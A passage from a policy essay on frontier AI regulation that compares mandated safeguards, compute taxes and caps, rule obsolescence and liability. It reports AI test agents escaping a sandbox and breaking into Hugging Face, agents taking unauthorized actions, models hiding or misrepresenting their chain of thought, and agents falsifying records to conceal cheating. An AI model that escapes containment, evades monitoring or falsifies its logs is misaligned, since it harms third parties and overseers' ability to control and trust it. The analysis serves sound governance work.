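A useful rule would have had to forbid the connection itself, not just require a "secure" environment. OpenAI's report describes the tests as taking place "in a secure environment", and the company would probably have told an inspector the same thing in June. The inspector would have found a sandbox and a set of network rules, but not flaws that nobody yet knew about. OpenAI later did roughly what such a rule would have required when it removed the software service from its research environment and at first blocked all outbound traffic.

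The duty to stop a run would have been easy to write, but it would also have needed a condition for restarting. OpenAI intervened on 5 July and was testing again two days later. It had fixed particular flaws, but the leaders responsible for incidents still didn't understand the significance of the agents' messages. A rule might forbid a restart until somebody outside the team has explained both the agents' behavior and the flaw they used.

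Live review is harder to judge. When OpenAI later ran its customer-facing review system on records of the attack, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI also found that a model could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. But OpenAI produced both results itself, after it knew what to look for. Testers sometimes need a model without its normal instructions, though they could still keep an outside reviewer running.

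In AISI's own tests that summer, agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models attacked "real people and organizations" (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). The tests reportedly found 19 unauthorized actions (Abdullahi, 2026, *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*). AISI had given the agents internet access to match what a real attacker would have, so they hadn't escaped. A strict ban on internet connections would have prevented the incident but made the test less realistic.

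After pausing its riskiest cyber tests, AISI tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Most testing resumed around the start of October. A government body and a private company independently settled on much the same measures, which is some evidence that lawmakers could require them.

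Regulators also have more incidents to learn from with this safeguard than with the other four. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehavior across all the major AI companies, and wants companies to log them and let independent researchers examine the worst. Sandbox escapes are now frequent, like outbreaks of food poisoning, and none has caused a catastrophe so far. One of the Hugging Face investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, was less comfortable relying on this and called the break-in a warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

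#### What a tax or cap would have changed

A tax on computing power would probably not have prevented the break-in. A test in a leaky sandbox uses about as much computing power as a test in a secure one, so the tax would have given OpenAI no reason to fix the leak. OpenAI might have launched fewer agents, but the 1,200 on the message board were already a small minority of the total. The tax would also have made it more expensive to have AI systems review the agents' actions.

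A cap on training might have prevented the break-in, depending on its level. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the strictest proposed, would have made it illegal for OpenAI to train a model of this kind, though a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP might not have. The strict cap would have prevented the break-in by stopping nearly all frontier development, whereas an isolation rule would have let OpenAI build the model and test it more carefully.

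#### How strong the isolation has to be

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, AISI reported. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps then built a much harder network called Zero Energy, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier simulations, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for models to find.

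On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models had broken into the network in every completed attempt, without human help.

| Model | Successful attempts | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models succeeded in all twelve attempts, which would happen less than 5% of the time if their true success rate were below about 78%. But AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. Real companies with alert security staff should do better than Zero Energy did.

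The simulation also tested whether a model could break into a network rather than out of a sandbox, but both require it to find openings that the designers overlooked. Constantin reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. Zero Energy followed much of good industry practice, so a law that required sandboxes to follow that practice would be too weak for models like these. The safest requirement may be to run the most dangerous tests on machines with no physical connection to anything else. Testers would then have to carry in every piece of software, which would slow the tests.

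The result also complicates RAND's security levels, which define attackers by staff and budget. A level 1 amateur could easily afford $168, and with an unrestricted copy of GPT-6.2 Astra would be a far more serious opponent than RAND had in mind in 2024. A developer would therefore need stronger protection than before to stay at the same level. A tax on computing power wouldn't solve this problem, because even a 100% tax would raise the price of the typical attack only to $336.

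### The case against a required list

Some of the people most familiar with the most capable models doubt that any list of safeguards would be enough. More than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Researchers had found no technical way to control these models. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

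The sources were anonymous, and "many" could mean a small share of the staff. But neither company contradicted them on the main point. OpenAI's spokesperson mentioned new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic's spokesperson conceded that "the hardest safety work is still ahead". If the doubters are right, a developer could meet all five requirements with a model that nobody can control. Its certificate of compliance would then make the model look safer than it is.

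A required safeguard can also stop working. OpenAI plans to monitor more of its models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. But Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it. A law requiring this monitoring could tie developers to a method that is already becoming less useful. Even ordinary records may become less reliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, Wijk and colleagues found false entries that agents had inserted while experimenting with ways to conceal their cheating. The falsifications were small and easy to spot, and the agents seldom seemed intent on deceiving people, but an inspector would rely on records like these.

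Required measures may also draw effort away from better ones. AISI's repairs occupied several teams and delayed its most important cyber tests by weeks. The repairs were probably worthwhile, but the delay shows that the same scarce experts do both the repairs and the testing. If Northgate's security engineers spent half their time documenting encryption that already worked, they would have less time to look for new security holes. OpenAI argues that checking security once is not enough because systems change constantly, and it recommends continuously using AI agents to attack one's own defenses. A company with a fixed budget might drop that work to pay for an annual inspection.

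Requiring outside investigations could also reduce developers' cooperation with regulators. Wijk and colleagues worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident, and they admit that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. If the law required such investigations, developers couldn't refuse them, but their staff might volunteer less information.

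These objections are stronger against a long, detailed list of requirements than against a short one. Banning network connections during dangerous tests and requiring developers to stop a run after an escape both take little paperwork. Partial solutions can also be useful when no complete one exists. Security that can't keep out a foreign intelligence service may still keep out a criminal gang, and DNA screening lowers one risk whatever happens with the others. But if no known safeguard can control a model, regulators have nothing adequate to mandate. The insiders who want to stop training are in effect asking for a very strict cap.

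## Can written rules keep up with AI?

Lawmakers need years to write a safety rule, and AI models change within months. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplace dangers, had taken more than seven years on average to issue a standard. A rule that lags this far behind may require useless precautions or miss new dangers. Taxes and caps also go out of date, so the useful comparison is how quickly each policy becomes outdated and how hard it is to update.

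### How fast models change

ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of unfamiliar games in which an AI system has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. When the test launched in March, ARC Prize (2026), the foundation behind it, reported that humans scored 100% and the best AI scored 0.26%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

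The test's designers had expected AI systems to need more moves than people, even in games that the systems could solve. Within six months, GPT-6 Astra was using fewer moves than the typical human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize plans to launch a successor to the test in early 2027. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that such rapid progress is common, with models now mastering within months tests that were meant to stay hard for years.

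A law that named such a test would also have to specify how to run it. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning setting and 17.5% at its "low" setting. With software that let it keep its reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% on the standard setup and 97.5% on an adapted one. If a law applied to every model that scored at least 50%, Google could cite the 49.8% to argue that Argon was exempt, and the regulator could cite the 97.5% to argue that it was covered.

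The cost of using AI is falling quickly too. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, something that costs $100 today will cost about $8 in a year and 60 cents in two. The cost falls 75-fold a year just after models first reach a score, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the decline at 5- to 10-fold a year, which is slower but still too fast for most legislatures to keep up with.

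Cheaper models also spread beyond the companies that a law covers. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the most advanced models by a year or less. If officials spent two years writing a rule in response to a dangerous model, people might be running a similar model at home before the rule took effect.

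Test scores probably exaggerate how fast AI's practical abilities change. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy, and ARC Prize says its games lack the complexity of the real world. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 trial in which six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, did some of Epoch's own work and none met the standard it expects of employees. This should offer regulators little reassurance, because a model that makes a poor employee may still be good at breaking into computers.

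### Europe's missing standards

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT came out. It gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

The worst delays have affected the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Act states these rules in general terms and leaves the details to technical standards from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. A company that follows an officially recognized standard is presumed to comply with the part of the law that the standard covers. In May 2023, the Commission requested the standards by April 2025, but the committees missed that deadline.

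In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties because companies still had no standards to follow. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates in May 2026:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as hiring software | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

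If the cost of reaching a given test score keeps falling 13-fold a year, it will fall about 30-fold during the 16-month postponement for stand-alone systems.

The postponement doesn't affect the Act's duties for models with systemic risk, which are the duties relevant to catastrophes. The Code of Practice contains the details of those duties. Independent experts drafted it in about ten months, finishing roughly two months late. The Code was quicker partly because it lets developers set many of their own criteria, and because its drafters didn't need national standards bodies to agree. Europe can evidently write rules for frontier AI within a year if it leaves the hardest technical decisions to the companies.

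### Thresholds based on training

The computing-power thresholds in most frontier AI laws go out of date because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That means it fell by a factor of almost three a year, with an estimated range of 1.8 to 5.3.

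More recent estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* also estimates that better algorithms cut costs about threefold a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition, but it measures the cost of running models rather than training them. A forum post titled *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues for a far higher rate. One commenter considered a 16- to 26-fold yearly drop in cost reasonable or slightly high, but thought it overstated the progress in algorithms. Developers can also train a small model on a larger model's answers, and the small model's training total then leaves out much of the computing that made it capable.

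The choice of rate makes an enormous difference to how long a threshold lasts:

| Yearly fall in computing power needed | What took 10²⁶ operations, two years later | Time until it takes 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 16-fold | 3.9 × 10²³ | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a developer could soon match one of today's regulated models while staying well below the 10²⁶-operation threshold in California, New York and Illinois.

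Whether this is a flaw depends on what the threshold is for. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend it as a first filter for models worth a closer look. The largest developers will usually reach a dangerous capability first, so watching them gives everyone else some warning. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Heim and Nicholas Brown similarly suggest that society can use the time before smaller developers catch up to prepare defenses. But if no good defense exists, the cheaper models those developers eventually build will be as dangerous as the first.

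A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning (2025) forecast that 45 to 148 models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028. They found that a relative threshold, such as one-tenth of the largest training run so far, would cover a steadier 14 to 16 new models a year. That would keep the regulator's workload manageable but release older models from the rules while they were still dangerous.

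Training totals also don't measure changes in performance after training. GPT-6 Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 99.9% with no change in its training. Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) criticizes training-compute thresholds partly because developers can improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) would instead regulate companies that spend above a set amount on AI research, perhaps $1 billion a year. This would easily cover the leading developers, since Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone. It would not cover a small company with an efficient and dangerous model.

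### Taxes and caps age too

Suppose a government charges $1 billion for a training run of 10²⁶ operations and keeps the rate per operation fixed. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a developer can train an equally capable model two years later and pay $111 million. The government would have to raise the rate ninefold to charge the same amount for the same capability.

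Lawmakers could write automatic increases into the tax, but they would have to guess the pace of progress. Based on the range that Ho and colleagues give, the right rate after four years could be from 11 to 780 times the original. If lawmakers guessed wrong, the tax might be trivial or might shut down the industry.

A cap has the same problem. The draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations is a third of what it took to train DeepSeek-V3, but after a year of threefold progress a developer could match that model within the limit. The EU lowers its cap on carbon emissions automatically, but only by a few percent of the starting level each year. To hold capabilities steady, a cap on AI training would have to fall by two-thirds a year.

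Monitoring such a cap would become harder each time it fell. After two years of threefold annual progress, the treaty's inspectors would have to watch for two H100 chips running for a week instead of 16 chips. Capping total computing power has a similar weakness, because some chips do more useful work per operation than others. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

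| Tool | How it goes out of date | What officials need to repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on computing power | Each operation yields more capability | A higher rate |
| Cap on computing power | Developers do more within the limit | A lower limit, and monitoring of smaller sites |
| Performance standard | Models outgrow or learn to recognize the test | A harder test and a new pass mark |
| Mandated safeguard | Attackers or models find a way around it | A new technical rule |
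| Management-based standard | The developer's plan falls behind its models | Inspectors who can tell that the plan is out of date |

Taxes and caps take less technical work to update than safeguards do, because changing a number is simpler than designing a test or a security rule. Even a tax that has become too low gives firms some reason to cut back, whereas an obsolete safeguard costs money and may protect nobody.

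Changing a tax rate can be politically harder than changing a technical rule, because legislatures usually keep control of tax rates. An agency with the power to write safety rules can at least act without a legislative vote. Congress last raised the federal gasoline tax in 1993, to 18.4 cents a gallon, and inflation has since cut its value by more than half.

Some mandated safeguards also go out of date much faster than others. A rule that names a particular filter or monitoring method might be obsolete by the next model, while a rule against connecting a dangerous test to the internet could remain useful for years because it doesn't depend on how much computing power the model took to train.

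### When the law ran ahead of technology

The Clean Air Act of 1970 is the usual example of a standard that made an industry invent something. Congress told carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by 90% in their 1975 models, and nitrogen oxides by 90% a year later. No carmaker had the technology to do this. The fine was up to $10,000 for each car that broke the limits.

In 1972, the Environmental Protection Agency refused carmakers' request for more time. A federal court sent the decision back the next year, partly because wrongly refusing a delay could do great economic damage. The agency then allowed an extra year but set interim limits strict enough that most American cars from the 1975 model year had catalytic converters, which turn carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons into carbon dioxide and water.

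Congress granted further delays in 1974 and 1977. The original limits took effect with the 1980 models for hydrocarbons and the 1981 models for carbon monoxide. Carmakers didn't begin to meet the original limit on nitrogen oxides until the 1994 models. The law eventually worked, but the government could never credibly threaten to shut down the car industry.

California had less success with electric cars. In 1990 it ordered large carmakers to make 2% of their sales in the state emission-free by 1998, rising to 10% by 2003. Batteries didn't improve fast enough, and in 1996 the state dropped the requirements for the years before 2003.

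An AI law could use the same method by setting a test that no current safeguard passes, such as withstanding expert attacks for 40 hours, and giving developers two years to pass it. This could suit protection against misuse, where testers can measure progress. It suits loss of control less well, because officials have no comparable way to measure that risk.

Postponement could also do more lasting harm with AI than it did with cars. When Congress gave carmakers more time, people breathed dirtier air for a few more years. If a government let a developer release a model whose safeguards weren't ready, the damage could be permanent. To avoid that risk, the law would have to forbid the release until the model met the standard, and officials would have to be willing to enforce the ban against some of the country's most valuable companies.

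### When technology outgrew the law

US nuclear rules had the opposite problem. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote most of them for large reactors cooled by ordinary water, and some named particular materials. Its rule on emergency cooling listed two alloys for the tubes that hold the fuel. When a manufacturer developed a newer alloy called M5, plants that wanted to use it had to apply for exemptions. The commission's table of minimum operating staff stopped at three reactors, so it didn't cover NuScale's plan to run 12 small reactors from a single control room.

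In January 2019, Congress gave the commission until the end of 2027 to write rules that could fit any type of reactor. Those rules, known as Part 53, let an applicant show how its own design meets general safety requirements. The staff's first full draft ran to more than 1,000 pages, and companies complained that it was no simpler than the old rules. The commission published a revised proposal in October 2024 and the final rule in March 2026. By then, it was also under a May 2025 presidential order to overhaul all of its regulations.

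Part 53 took seven years, which was faster than Congress required, but in that time frontier AI models went from writing passable paragraphs to proving theorems. Flexible rules like Part 53 also take more expertise to apply, because officials can no longer check a new reactor against a list and have to judge each applicant's analysis instead.

The evidence is mixed on how much regulation is to blame for the cost of nuclear power. The physicist Bernard Cohen, who supported nuclear power, argued in 1990 that constantly changing safety rules had quadrupled the cost of a plant, partly because builders had to redo finished work. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) studied five decades of American construction data and found that "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, caused more than half of the increase in plant costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than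 doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase.

The two accounts overlap, because changing a rule during construction also increases supervision and lowers productivity. Nobody has a reliable estimate of regulation's share. But if Cohen is even partly right, frequent changes to a rule can be expensive in themselves. AI developers would probably suffer less, because software is easier to alter than concrete, but a data center built to one security standard could be costly to rebuild for another.

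### Ways to keep a rule current

Lawmakers can require the *state of the art* instead of a specific method, as the EU's AI Act does for testing models. The duty then gets stricter as methods improve, without a new vote. Germany's nuclear law works this way, and the country's Constitutional Court upheld it in 1978, reasoning that rigid rules would hold back both technology and safety. But a developer may not know what the law requires until a regulator or judge decides. In a young field, even the best available method may be poor, yet a developer that uses it still complies.

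#### Agencies and expiry dates

Congress or a state legislature could set the goals and let an agency write and update the details. The agency could hire specialists and respond to incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. But American agencies are slow. Workplace standards take seven years on average, and companies can challenge each new rule in court. Those challenges have had a better chance since 2024, when the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. A legislature that wanted quick updates would have to spell out the agency's powers in detail, including the power to issue temporary emergency rules.

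An expiry date forces lawmakers to reconsider a rule, but they may let a useful one lapse. The United States had security standards to keep terrorists from stealing or attacking dangerous chemicals, and the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 in July 2023 to extend them. One senator objected, the Senate didn't vote in time, and the program expired. Opponents of an AI rule with an expiry date would likewise only need to delay its renewal to end it. If the law instead requires a review but keeps the rule in force until somebody changes it, the rule won't lapse through delay, but lawmakers will be under less pressure to act.

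#### From principles to rules

Jonas Schuett and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend starting with broad principles and making them more specific as knowledge improves. Officials would first require developers to follow principles, such as keeping their weights secure, and would supervise them closely. Officials would then write detailed rules for the practices that had worked, which might include encrypting the weights and limiting how fast data can leave the building.

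This sequence would let officials write detailed rules for weight security now and rely on principles for loss of control. But the early stage depends on a strong regulator, which Schuett and colleagues say governments urgently need to build. Without one, developers would interpret the principles for themselves.

Britain's Financial Services Authority relied heavily on principles before the 2008 financial crisis and failed to stop banks from taking reckless risks. Its chief executive, Hector Sants, said afterward that the approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". AI supervisors would have less experience to draw on than bank supervisors, who had seen banks fail before.

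#### Private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and governments would take away the license of any that failed to deliver the required results. Private regulators could pay for expertise that governments can't afford, and could update their methods without a vote or a formal rulemaking.

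Private regulators might compete by being lenient. Before 2008, credit rating agencies earned their fees from the companies whose securities they rated, and they gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking the regulators' results. That could work for self-driving cars, where officials can count accidents. But if a type of catastrophe has never happened, lenient regulators and excellent ones would have the same record on it. The government would then have to judge their methods, which is the task it wanted to delegate.

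Other proposals make private oversight voluntary and offer legal protection to developers who take part. SB 813, a 2025 California bill that never became law, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers. A certified developer could have used its certificate as a defense in lawsuits over harm from its model. The bill's supporters hoped that private bodies would update their requirements faster than legislators could, and that developers would join to reduce their legal risk.

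A developer under such a scheme would have reason to look for the most lenient certifier, and once certified it would have less to lose from a dangerous release. The protection is also worth least for the worst disasters. If a catastrophe would bankrupt a company anyway, a defense against claims it could never pay gives it hardly any reason to accept strict rules against catastrophes.

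## What makes a developer comply?

A safety rule changes what a developer does only if breaking the rule costs more than following it. Suppose a law requires a safeguard that would cost Northgate $50 million, and the largest fine for leaving it out is $1 million. If Northgate's managers look only at the fine, they will skip the safeguard and save at least $49 million. The mandate then works like a tax of at most $1 million, and a badly designed one, because Northgate owes the same amount whether the missing safeguard leaves a small danger or a large one.

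Northgate's expected bill is even lower, because officials won't catch every violation. Write C for the cost of the safeguard, F for the fine and q for the chance that officials discover the violation and prove it. A developer that thinks only about money complies if

C < q(F + L),

where L is everything else it would lose. If L is zero and q is one in ten, the fine would have to exceed $500 million before a $50 million safeguard was worth buying. Even at the higher rate that New York and Illinois charge repeat offenders, a state would have to prove 18 violations to collect more than $50 million.

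A small fine can make behavior worse. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) describes an experiment at ten day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. Six of the centers began charging parents 10 shekels, about $3, for picking up a child late. The number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centers dropped the fine. Parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of extra child care. Companies may not respond as parents do, but a legal department might similarly treat a maximum fine of $1 million as the price of skipping a safeguard.

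### What else a developer could lose

L isn't zero, because Northgate could be ordered to withdraw its model. It expects to earn $2 billion from the model. If it earns this evenly over a year, a one-month withdrawal would cost it about $167 million. A 30% chance of such an order would therefore justify the $50 million safeguard even without a fine. The European Commission can order a model off the market itself, while an American state generally has to persuade a judge to do so.

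Bad publicity can drive away customers, employees and investors, but only if somebody finds out what happened. Reputation therefore protects customers least against dangers they can't see. They notice when a chatbot insults them, for example, but can't tell whether its developer encrypts the model's weights.

Fines and lost sales mostly cost shareholders money. Executives who could lose their own savings have a more direct reason to insist on a safeguard. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, seeking to hold Altman personally liable. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) puts the penalties at up to $10,000 per violation. The suit is about harm to ChatGPT's users, including minors, rather than catastrophe. But personal liability could also lead executives to keep warnings about risk out of their written records.

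### California's suit against OpenAI

California is now trying several of these threats at once. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards.

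Bonta is using general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which weren't written for AI. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation from both OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would be about $400,000.

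When a company has misled people, courts can count each communication as a separate violation. A California appeals court did this in 2022 when it upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. OpenAI could therefore pay far more for its statements about safety than for the break-in itself. This gives other developers a reason to be honest, but also to promise less.

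The Associated Press reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) that, in addition to penalties, Bonta is asking a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. If the judge ordered OpenAI to isolate its tests better, the order would amount to a mandated safeguard for one company, imposed after the damage was done.

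OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has found. Pusateri also pointed to technical reports the company has published and safeguards it has strengthened since July. If every lab has the problem, that is a reason for a rule that covers all of them, whatever happens to OpenAI in court.

California filed the suit four months after the break-in. The state says that by then OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. A four-month wait is tolerable when the victim is a company that can repair its systems, but a suit filed that late would be no help against an engineered pandemic.

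### When is a lawsuit better than a rule?

The economist Steven Shavell gave the standard answer to this question in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, a 1983 working paper published in a law journal in 1984. He bases the choice between liability and regulation on four things: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue the injurer, and how much each system costs to run.

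Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the firm, which makes sense if the firm knows more than officials do. An AI developer knows its own models better than officials do, but neither side knows the chance of a catastrophe, and their estimates may differ by a factor of 20 or more. Officials may also know more about some threats, such as which foreign spies are trying to steal a company's model weights. Developers' knowledge is therefore a reason to use liability for AI, but a weaker one than in most industries.

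The ability to pay points firmly toward regulation, because a catastrophe could cost many times what any developer is worth.

The chance of escaping a lawsuit also weakens a developer's reason to comply. If a terrorist used a downloaded model on a private computer to design a virus, investigators might never learn which model it was. After a bad enough disaster, there might be no working courts. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) gives a subtler example. Suppose Meta publishes a model, Chinese labs learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that hurts people. A court couldn't plausibly hold Meta liable, even though publishing the model contributed to the harm.

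Administrative cost usually favors liability, since courts act only when something goes wrong, while inspectors need salaries every year. But there are only a few frontier developers to inspect, and an agency with a budget of $100 million a year would be cheap if it prevented even a tenth of an expected loss of $2 billion.

Shavell concludes that liability suits the typical accident, and that the law should directly constrain activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment. Catastrophic AI risk looks much more like one of these hazards than a typical accident.

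### A bill too large to pay

Suppose a smaller developer than Northgate has $20 billion of assets and is about to release a model that could do $100 billion of harm. Everyone, including the developer, puts the chance of that harm at 2%, so the expected harm is $2 billion. But the developer can't lose more than it has, so it expects to pay only 2% of $20 billion, or $0.4 billion.

This gap is the judgment-proof problem. It is separate from the problem of an optimistic developer, because it arises even when everyone agrees on the risk. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, works out what it does to precautions. Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, H the harm and y the firm's assets. Society wants the lowest possible value of

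x + p(x)H,

but a firm that doesn't mind risk minimizes x + p(x)y if y is less than H. Consider a safeguard that would cut the risk from 2% to 1%. It prevents $1 billion of expected harm, so it is worth up to $1 billion. The developer's own expected bill falls by only $0.2 billion, so it won't pay more than that.

A negligence rule can narrow the gap. *Strict liability* makes a firm pay for any harm it causes, while *negligence* makes it pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. If courts treat the safeguard as reasonable care, a developer that buys it avoids the whole $0.4 billion bill, so it will pay up to that much for the safeguard.

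| Who decides | Most they would spend to halve the risk |
|---|---|
| A planner who counts all the harm | $1 billion |
| Developer with $20 billion, under negligence | $0.4 billion |
| Developer with $20 billion, under strict liability | $0.2 billion |

Negligence fits better here because it resembles a mandated safeguard that courts enforce after harm occurs. It has the same weakness, since a court has to know what reasonable care is. Weil prefers strict liability because it gives developers a reason to invent new precautions, while negligence rewards only well-established ones. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model state law that would impose strict liability by declaring frontier AI development an abnormally dangerous activity. Developers couldn't defend themselves by arguing that the AI had acted on its own.

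The judgment-proof problem also affects the decision to release a model. The developer expects to pay $0.4 billion, so it will release any model that earns more than that, even though a release is worthwhile only if its benefits exceed $2 billion. As Shavell points out, safety regulation doesn't fully correct this. After the developer installs the safeguard, $1 billion of expected harm remains, and the developer expects to pay only $0.2 billion of it.

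Shavell reviews several remedies besides regulation, and all have problems. The law could require firms to have enough assets to pay for the worst accident. In this example, that would shut out every developer worth less than $100 billion, including careful ones that could easily afford the $2 billion of *expected* harm. Prison sentences can deter people who have too little money to fear a fine, but prisons are expensive for society. The law could also make another party, such as a parent company, pay for the harm, which helps if that party has money and can control what the injurer does.

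A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make all frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them couldn't pay. Five developers with $20 billion each could together just cover $100 billion in damages. Developers would have a strong reason to watch one another, but even the most careful company could go bankrupt because of another's carelessness.

### Why use both?

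Regulation and liability fail for different reasons, so a government might do better with both. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that using the two together is generally better than using either alone. In the model, regulators make mistakes because they don't know each firm's risk, while liability is too weak because some firms escape lawsuits or can't pay.

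For example, suppose a safety level of x costs a developer x²/2, in millions of dollars. Each unit of safety prevents $12 million of expected harm at a large developer and $4 million at a small one, so the ideal levels are 12 and 4. The regulator knows only that the ideal levels average 8. The large developer could pay for all the harm it might do, while the small one could pay for a quarter of the harm it might do.

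| Policy | Safety at the large developer | Safety at the small developer | Loss compared with the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | 12 | 1 | $4.5 million |
| Best uniform standard alone | 8 | 8 | $16 million |
| Liability plus a minimum of 4 | 12 | 4 | None |

The minimum standard stops the small developer from neglecting safety, and liability makes the large one do more than the minimum. The best minimum is also lower with liability than without it, so the small developer isn't forced to overspend.

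Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson (1990) reach a similar conclusion in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, which models firms that don't know exactly how much care a court will demand. Under negligence alone, these firms may take too little care or too much. A minimum standard can correct this, and lawmakers should again set it lower than they would without liability. This uncertainty is severe in AI because courts have had hardly any chance to decide what reasonable care means for a frontier developer.

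But these results depend on liability being a strong enough incentive. If both developers in the table could pay only a fifth of the harm, liability alone would lead them to safety levels of 2.4 and 0.8. The best policy would be a standard of 8 for both, and adding liability would change nothing, because neither developer would go beyond 8 to avoid a lawsuit. For the largest catastrophes, the case for combining a standard with liability therefore requires some way of making developers pay before the catastrophe happens.

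### Making developers pay before a catastrophe

#### Damages for near misses

Under Weil's proposal, if an AI system does limited harm but could easily have caused a disaster, a court would add *punitive damages*, which go beyond the victim's losses, to cover the risk the developer took.

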